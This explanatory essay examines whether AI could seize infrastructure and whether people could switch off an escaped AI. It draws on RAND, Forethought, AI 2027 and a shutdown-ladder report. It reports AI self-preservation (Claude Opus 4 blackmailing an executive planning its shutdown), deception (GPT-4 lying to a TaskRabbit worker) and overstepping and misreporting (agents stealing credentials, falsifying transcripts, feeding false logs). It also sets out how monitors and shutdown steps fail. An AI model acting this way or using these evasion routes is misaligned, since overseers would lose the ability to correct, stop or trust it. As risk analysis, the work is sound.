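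The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing code will not remove them, and users have to switch to different methods. The US government has already approved *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and rest on mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

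Utilities and factories will probably take longer to change their encryption. A software company can update its servers centrally, but a power company may have devices in thousands of substations, some too old to run the new methods. The consequences would be worst if the weaknesses let someone forge *digital signatures*, the codes that prove who issued a payment or a software update. A forger could then install software on every device that accepts software signed by a particular manufacturer. The companies have not disclosed whether signatures are at risk. The oldest controllers don't check signatures, so attackers can already control them without exploiting these weaknesses.

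Two companies found such weaknesses at about the same time, which suggests that others could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The two companies warned the government and restricted access to their results, but an AI acting against people would keep such a discovery secret, so defenders would not know they needed to hurry.

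#### Defence and repair

Defenders can use the same abilities. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. Today's models are much stronger. Defenders also have the source code, permission to test it and, usually, more computers than an intruder. For software that updates automatically, AI may well help defenders more than attackers.

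Industrial equipment is harder to defend. Installing a fix may mean stopping a plant, so operators often wait months for planned maintenance, and some manufacturers no longer support their older products. An AI that finds a flaw and writes a fix in an afternoon cannot shorten that wait. After an attack, though, AI could help people work out what happened, as it did at Hugging Face, and tools like EPRI's could help operators find the fault that set off many alarms. The speed of physical repairs would still depend on crews and spare parts.

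An AI with present abilities could plausibly cause serious local outages. Seizing and running a national grid against its operators' wishes would be far harder, because staff could disconnect the computers and work many of the switches by hand. Companies will be less able to do this if they dismiss the people who know how, so handing operations to AI would also make it easier for an AI to keep control of a grid it had seized.

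### Money, hired people and persuasion

An AI may be able to control infrastructure indirectly by influencing the people who run it. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay suggests that AIs could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies, and get people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. These suggestions are conjecture, but AIs have already earned money, hired help and changed people's minds on a small scale.

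No AI is publicly known to have built up large wealth that people could not take away. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It sold some goods below cost and lost more than a fifth of its starting $1,000. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. Truth Terminal promoted a cryptocurrency whose total value briefly passed $1 billion, but the chatbot's human creator oversaw both the account and the money, so it did not control its fortune.

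An AI could hire people to do things it can't do itself. While testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, researchers had it ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had given GPT-4 the goal and helped it use the website, so the test did not show it acting independently.

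For more serious work, the best evidence comes from people who hire recruits they never meet. In March 2024, men set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Their organizer had taken instructions from Russia's Wagner group over Telegram. An AI with money could send the same messages. But recruits like these are unreliable, and the police caught the men.

**Persuasion.** In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Arguing for the truth presumably helped the model, and changing an opinion is easier than getting an engineer to sabotage a power station.

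An AI may win more human help through affection than through argument. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users said it felt like losing a friend. GPT-4o is not known to have asked anyone to defend it. A model that did ask, and sought allies among the staff of a bank or a power company, could get help that no security update would prevent.

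**Threats.** In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail by giving them control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to protect itself. Because the executive was fictional, the experiment could not measure whether a real one would have given in or called the security team.

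## Does AI's need for human labour and supply chains protect people?

AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity, cooling and repairs. Even an AI that seized a power grid would need people to keep the grid running. Some critics conclude that AI could not exterminate humanity, because an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, an online essay, calls this outcome "mass suicide".

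Knowledge may be even harder to replace than labour. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay on transformative AI (TAI) from the research group AI Impacts, points out that the people who make AI chips have expertise that other organizations have struggled to copy. Much of it isn't in any manual. An AI that killed these people before learning their jobs would have to get thousands of unfamiliar tasks right without their help.

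The essay also considers whether an AI would care about its own survival. An AI with long-term goals would, because it has to exist to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not, but it would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. The objection therefore applies to most of the AIs people worry about. It doesn't apply to an AI that wrongly believes it can manage without people, or to one that would achieve its goal by killing them.

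### From the quarry to the data centre

Chips are probably the hardest thing for an AI to replace. Making an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 takes work in many countries, and at several stages only a few companies can do it.

| Stage | Where the supply comes from |
|---|---|
| Melting silicon to grow crystals | Crucibles of very pure quartz, mostly from mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Slicing the crystals into wafers | Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half |
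| Printing the finest circuits | Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines, and only Zeiss, in Germany, makes their mirrors |
| Making the processor | TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory | Nearly all from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Joining processor and memory | Mostly TSMC, with an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company |
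| Powering the data centre | Large transformers, which can take two to four years to arrive |

Making an advanced AI processor takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. Each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines has over 100,000 parts, from suppliers that rely on suppliers of their own. No country can make these processors without help from other countries, and an AI that killed everyone would have to take over every stage to keep making them.

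An AI that lost human labour and supply chains would not have to replace them immediately, because existing chips would keep working for years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded roughly 200 failures of the chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 8% of chips would fail each year, and half would have failed after a little over eight years. Of a million chips, about 125,000 would still work after 25 years, which by Karnofsky's figure is enough to run more than a million copies of a human-level AI. The chips might last longer, since some of the faults were probably repairable and an AI without replacements could run its hardware more gently.

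Electricity would fail much sooner. Data centres typically store a few days of fuel for their backup generators, and most power stations need fuel deliveries or regular staff attention. Solar panels can last 25 years or more, but most home systems switch off when the grid does, so a person or a robot would have to rewire them. The 63 H100s that could hold a model with five trillion weights draw about 44 kilowatts. The panels on a typical American home average about one kilowatt over day and night, so this small cluster would need the panels from at least 44 roofs, as well as batteries and cooling.

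At first, then, such an AI would need robots more than new chips. With a few hundred robots as capable as a good electrician, it could collect chips and solar panels from empty buildings, and it might have decades to learn to make its own. It could also build a simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have optimized for cost. For example, electron-beam machines can draw finer lines than ASML's machines. They are too slow for mass production, but an AI with no customers might accept the slower speed. The objection therefore holds only until AIs have enough capable robots to survive and rebuild, which may be long before they could run the whole present economy.

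### Taking power while still needing people

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, calls AIs *self-sufficient* if they could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely after every person had died. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives her view that this "seems like a requirement" for AIs to cause full human extinction.

An AI may not need to be self-sufficient to take power. Human rulers depend on other people for food and weapons, and some have still become tyrants. In German-occupied Europe during the Second World War, local people kept most of the railways and power stations running because they needed their wages and feared punishment. An AI that controlled money or weapons could likewise pay or threaten the workers who maintained it. It could also deceive them about who they were working for.

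A superintelligence might not have to change much to get the human labour it needs. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that people already work long hours to build data centres, make chips and expand the power supply, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of them.

People with essential skills would still have some bargaining power, because they could strike or sabotage the machines. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and ASML more than 40,000, and power, mining and construction need many more. But an AI that needed several million technicians, along with the farmers and doctors who support them, would not need most of the world's eight billion people, so its dependence on human labour would give it no reason to keep the rest alive.

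People's bargaining power could also decline long before AIs were self-sufficient. Cotra suggests asking how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AIs' instructions. If only a chip plant's engineers know how to run it, they could close it by going on strike. But if an AI can talk any healthy adult through the job over an earpiece, it can replace the strikers within days.

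### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, the American research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. They considered only whether it could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count a scenario as extinction if anyone could survive and rebuild the population.

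Launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Disease was a plausible threat, but a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The researchers thought that a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

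A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Climate change from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls the use of these gases a true extinction threat but finds it unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone trying to make that much gas would have to hide an enormous chemical industry from international monitors.

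The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last of these is self-sufficiency. In the disease scenario, according to the report, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then be unable to hunt down the survivors, which may save the species, but billions of people would already be dead. AI's dependence on people is therefore much better protection against extinction than against catastrophe.

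Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans, and could order some people to kill others, as human governments have done in genocides. This is a fair criticism of RAND's study, which is organized around three particular weapons. But it assumes that the AI could stay in control, which would be difficult while it relied on the people it was killing.

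### Robots that build robots

AIs could end this reliance if machines did the physical work of mines, power stations and factories, including making more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how such an economy might grow. In their account, AIs first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot economy copies itself about once a year using current physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

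If the number of robots doubles every *T* years, a starting population of *N*₀ grows after *t* years to

*N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

One million robots would become about a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, but only 32 million if it doubled every two years. The starting number matters less, since 100,000 robots doubling every year would reach a billion in just over 13 years. The robots could keep doubling only if their mines, factories and power supply grew too.

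That requirement is why the estimate is a year and not much less. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working around the clock, the robot would do about $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. But it would also need tools, materials, electricity and a building, which take longer to pay for themselves.

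In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. It makes about 750,000 cars a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. The estimate leaves out the steel mills, mines and parts suppliers that the factory relies on.

Binder includes them by using *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Combined with data on each industry's equipment, the tables show how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made. He finds that a fully automated economy could then double its physical output about once a year. If it reinvested half, doubling would take 20 months. His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* finds that output would still double in just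 over two years if robots and computing power cost ten times his central estimate and factories ran no harder than today. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, better-suited production methods cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

These rates are for an economy already built to make machines. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total output will take several years to double and electricity generation will take about four years.

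Economists' models also support the general idea. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviewed several and found that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more of themselves, even if AI did not automate research. For *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse interviewed Binder about his calculations. According to a note introducing a repost of the interview, the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

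Some readers of Binder's work expect chip production to be the bottleneck. He replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could afford to spend much more on them. This addresses the cost but not fully the delay, because extra concrete or steel can't replace a chipmaking machine that only ASML makes.

Rapid growth is also possible without self-sufficiency. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. But if those people died, production would stop. An AI that meant to kill everyone would have to automate the last few tasks, even if they added little to output.

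### How many robots are there?

Today's robots are very far from being able to run an economy. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
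| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because few of the robots can do useful work. Robot arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI is starting to change this. According to Binder, robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, though these tasks are much easier than repairing an electrical transformer.

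If robots suddenly became much more capable, factories and parts would limit how fast production could rise. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can be faster. The scarcest parts are precision *reducers*, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

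Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million humanoids working day and night would work as many hours as 42 million full-time employees. Industry now employs roughly 800 million people worldwide, so even a very successful expansion would not soon replace them. However, Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

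Forecasters disagree about how long AI will take to become self-sufficient. Cotra calls it "a pretty late milestone" but thinks it more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, thinks that unlikely. The robot figures seem to support Lee's view unless AI greatly speeds up manufacturing, as Cotra expects.

### An AI that waits

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which an AI takes power years before it can do without people. At the end of 2027, an AI called Agent-5 still has almost no robots of its own, but it has become a trusted adviser to the American government. The authors consider this probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control of their future.

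In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply. Investors pay for the factories, and people build them by following Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month. The two countries then agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which secretly serves the AIs' interests. In mid-2030, with robots running a vast economy, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

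In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, Agent-5's dependence on human labour keeps people alive for two and a half years, but not in charge. Their note gives two reasons why Agent-5 doesn't act sooner. People with nuclear weapons might stop it permanently if it moved too early, and waiting a few years would reduce what it could eventually gain from expanding into space by only a tiny fraction.

Waiting makes sense for an AI that expects its position to improve. An AI might have to act before it was ready if its developer planned to replace it next month or if a hostile rival was close behind. The story avoids this problem by having the American and Chinese AIs make a deal.

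*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see ordinary robot factories and attack them before the AI could finish building them. In *AI 2027*, people see the factories but regard them as a source of jobs, profits and weapons. This is believable, since governments already compete to attract factories. But the scenario depends on its AI, Agent-5, hiding its aims for years from everyone who could stop it.

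The pace of construction is harder to believe. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, which is above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids, and the story reaches that rate two years earlier. The story doesn't specify how many of its robots are humanoids, and a superintelligence is directing the work, so the figure is not impossible. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the scenario was roughly the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. If robot production took several years longer, the AI would also have to keep its secret for longer.

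### Could new technology shorten the wait?

Some writers on AI risk think a superintelligence would not need millions of robots. Living cells build copies of themselves from common materials, so an AI might design microscopic machines that did the same and could also make computers. *AI 2027* imagines an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans within two months. An AI with such technology could do without most of the supply chain, and people would have little time to notice what it was doing.

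The main objection is that new machines take time to build and test. ASML shipped its first prototypes for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light in 2006, and chips made that way did not go on sale until 2019. Even if building and testing took only half of those 13 years, an AI that did all of the thinking instantly would still have needed more than six years. Self-copying machines that work outside a laboratory would be a bigger advance than a new way of printing chips.

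Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, while measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that researchers had measured over half a century. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying machines, so an AI would probably have to run many of the experiments. It could run thousands at once if it had enough laboratories and people or robots to staff them.

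Better software might shorten the wait without any new physical technology. If an AI found a way to run on a tenth of the chips, it would also need about a tenth of the electricity, and its stock of spare chips would last longer. But it would still need people or robots to do repairs, such as replacing a burnt-out transformer.

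## Could people switch off an AI that had escaped control?

People can easily stop an AI if they know which computers it is running on and control those computers. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, says "you literally unplug a cable" and calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial."

People could cut the network connection or the power to the building where an AI is running. Cutting the network connection stops the AI from affecting anything outside the building but leaves it running, so investigators can still study it. Cutting the power also stops the computation and destroys whatever the instances have not saved. Neither step deletes the weights, so whoever holds them can start the model again.

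Someone still has to decide to stop the AI and find every machine it uses. In July, OpenAI took hours to act on an alert about its agents and then overlooked one version of the model that was still running. Engineers also design cloud services to move work elsewhere automatically if a machine or even a whole building goes offline. The cloud company can turn this feature off, but if a power company disconnected one data centre, the AI might just move to another.

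Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far, but he says stopping an AI worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Six steps between monitoring and the power grid

Many cases would fall between these extremes. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers a moderately dangerous AI that runs on identifiable hardware but that its developer cannot or will not stop. It puts the possible responses by American companies and authorities in order, ending with the least precise and most costly.

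| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Cancel its credentials and disconnect it voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts or passwords that no person knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer does not control |
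| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre landlords | They miss one connection, or the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

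In the worked example, a medium-sized company licenses a frontier model's weights, adapts them for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring doesn't detect the attacks. Step 2 fails because the agent has created more credentials under the company's billing account, and nobody has a complete list. Step 3 fails because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

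None of this requires superintelligence. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and falsified parts of their transcripts, though crudely. The unusual licence isn't essential either, since a developer would have no more control over an agent built on an open-weight model. But the data-centre operator could still switch off the right machines at step 4, and probably would once it had seen good evidence. Most of the harm in the example occurs because nobody notices for weeks.

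The six steps offer less protection than their number suggests, because their failures are not independent. If each step failed a fifth of the time and the failures were independent, all six would fail together in only about one case in 15,600. But nobody attempts the other five steps while detection is failing, so the six together would fail at least a fifth of the time. Colgan and colleagues add that a complete failure is "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange", since a capable AI could cause several of the failures itself. It might deceive or threaten the people who could order a shutdown, or corrupt the computers that would carry one out.

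They also exclude any AI that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and say that switching off such an AI is unlikely to work. They believe some agents can already move rapidly to almost any device, which seems too strong, given how many chips a frontier model needs. But getting a court order could easily take longer than a small model took to copy itself in tests, so this exception already matters for small models.

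### Backup power and legal powers

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. Officials would first have to find the AI, and the places that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the places that could have trained it. A cluster big enough to run a frontier model could fit in a corner of a building that serves many other customers. The building's operator can switch off just those racks, but the power company can usually only cut off the whole building, including any servers that hospitals or banks keep there.

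Cutting off grid power might not shut down a data centre, because data centres have batteries that take over immediately and generators that start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. *Personal Power Plants*, an article from the law firm Holland & Hart, describes how voltage fluctuations in the summer of 2024 made 60 data centres near Washington switch to on-site power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid at once.

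Officials could block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out. That would work if the AI had no other computers to move to, but otherwise it would have days to move. Some data centres generate all their own electricity with gas turbines, so the power company has nothing to disconnect and officials would have to cut off the gas.

Existing US emergency laws are poorly suited to shutting down a rogue AI. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, but Congress intended that power for keeping electricity flowing, not for cutting off a customer. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but it is unclear whether a rogue program in an American building would count as such a threat. If companies refused to act voluntarily, Colgan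 and colleagues think the realistic option would be to go to court, and they call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

They grant that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. The gap they identify matters in a less extreme case, when an AI is doing serious damage but nobody is yet prepared to break the law to stop it. A shutdown would also be least disruptive at that stage.

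### Stopping an AI worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) supposes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States could take alone at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and hostile software.

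A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and many data centres are somewhat similar. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

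The number of warheads is another problem. One explosion produces a field of at least three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Nuclear detonations meant to disable the AI's computers with electromagnetic pulses could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck power grids, and if the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have destroyed equipment they needed to fight it.

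#### Turning off the internet

Internet carriers use the *border gateway protocol* to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet this way in January 2011, but it had to command only a few companies. To do this worldwide, the United States would have to control nearly all the largest carriers at once, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also start reversing the withdrawals.

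The *domain name system*, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But if they shut the servers down, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and ignore the names, which are mainly for people's convenience.

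Cutting the internet's physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around, but it would also be much harder for people to do. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would remain.

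The connections left after a partial shutdown would be more useful for coordination than for copying. At ten megabits a second, five terabytes of weights would take 46 days to send, while a page of instructions would take a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown could therefore slow the spread of a large model considerably, but it would not remove existing copies and might leave them able to plan together. People would have to find and delete those copies without the internet, which they also use to run hospitals, payments and factories. Facebook had a similar problem on a smaller scale in October 2021, when a faulty update cut its network off from the internet. Its services were down for about six hours, and engineers struggled to fix the fault because their own tools and door badges relied on the same network.

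#### Software that fights back

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other programs against the AI. One kind, *digital vermin*, would copy itself from computer to computer and waste processing power so that the AI could not use it. A *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either kind would have to be as good as the rogue AI at breaking into computers. Vermin would also take processing power from the computers' owners, and if the vermin's makers included an off switch, the rogue AI might find it.

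The hunter/killer AI's operators could give it entire data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that might have to run on stolen machines. But to win, it might need so much freedom that people could no longer control it. Vermeer considers such software more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools "may not offer effective solutions" to an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention essential. This is a fair conclusion about one country acting alone at short notice, but considering only that case excludes some of the more promising responses. A frontier model needs large clusters of chips, and governments that had agreed on a plan in advance could search for those clusters and shut them down country by country. Vermeer says that earlier coordination could make other options available.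 Governments can at least rehearse the decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Would people agree to a shutdown?

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Duncan Sabien accepts that people could physically turn off servers and power grids, but doubts that they would agree to do it in time. He imagines researchers discovering that turning off the internet for three days would avert a catastrophe. He argues that no authority is trusted by both the American left and right, let alone by Europe, Russia and China, and that people with something to lose would organize against the plan.

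Sabien gives a historical example of a much smaller request. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. The comparison is weak, since honouring an inventor is a poor reason to endanger anyone. Sabien admits that a real threat would motivate people more, but only if they believed in it. A long blackout can kill hundreds of people, as the one in Texas did in 2021. Anyone proposing a deliberate blackout would be asking the public to accept that some people would certainly die, in order to prevent deaths that might never happen.

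Sabien also thinks the right moment would be hard to recognize, because a shutdown seems premature while AI is weak, and people depend on AI by the time it is dangerous. If AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves from 100 a week to 200, he argues, removing it would amount to killing 100 patients a week. That would be a strong argument against switching off all AI, but few emergencies would require that. A hospital that had prepared could replace a dangerous model with another company's or with an older version.

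People can depend on an AI emotionally as well as practically, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Most of the other things that make an AI hard to switch off would require it to have particular abilities, such as growing faster than people could react, hiding its aims, keeping spare copies or threatening retaliation. Either kind of dependence can develop around an AI with none of these abilities, because it comes from people finding the AI useful.

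Companies have a more immediate reason to hesitate, because shutting down an AI could cost them revenue. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. They say developers who saw AIs planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. Vermeer likewise told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch" even where one would be trivial to build.

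But lost revenue can't explain OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking test continue, because the test earned nothing. Stopping it would have wasted some staff time and computing. The responders seem to have misjudged the danger. More responders with the same understanding would probably have made the same choice, so better alerts and rules about when to stop might help more than reducing commercial pressure.

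Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would avoid all of these problems by hiding its intentions until it had code running elsewhere, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. By the time its operators noticed, they would be unable to switch it off. This plan requires the AI to conceal its intentions and get its code running elsewhere without making an early mistake. If weaker AIs try first and fail, as OpenAI's agents did, people get a warning, which they then have to act on.

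### Costly systems that people stopped quickly

Governments and companies sometimes stop valuable systems within hours. In the most relevant case, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company decided it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and did so that evening. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that access would begin returning the next day.

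| What stopped | How quickly | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Civil flights over the United States, September 2001 | About two and a half hours after the order | Two days |
| Most of Egypt's internet, January 2011 | Within about half an hour | Five days |
| Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the US East Coast's fuel, May 2021 | Just over an hour after staff found a ransom note | Five days |
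| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (Kahn) | The same evening as the order | 19 days |

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it, even while preparing to sell shares to the public. Colonial's managers shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline without waiting for an order, because they feared the attack on their office computers might spread. So the prospect of lost revenue does not always delay a shutdown, especially when the law requires one or the owner fears something worse.

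In all four cases, however, a single authority or company could give the order, everyone expected the system to return, and nothing in the system resisted. Anthropic's older models also stayed available, so its customers lost less than they would have in a full shutdown. Anyone trying to switch off an escaped AI that had copied itself to other people's computers would have none of these advantages.

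The legal power behind the Anthropic order would be of little use against such an AI. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip equipment to China, but never so broadly. The order stopped two products because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users. It did not require anyone to turn off a computer, and a licence requirement would not stop an AI that was running without permission.

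People can also be slow to act when a threat is ambiguous. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, but airlines kept flying the model until a second crash killed 157 more the following March. Regulators around the world then grounded it within days. By early April 2020, about half of humanity had accepted some form of lockdown against Covid-19 without a world authority to order it, but the virus had already reached most countries. These cases count against Sabien's view that large-scale coordination is practically impossible. They also suggest that coordination tends to come after visible harm, which might be too late to stop an AI that can copy itself.

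### Proposals for a switch

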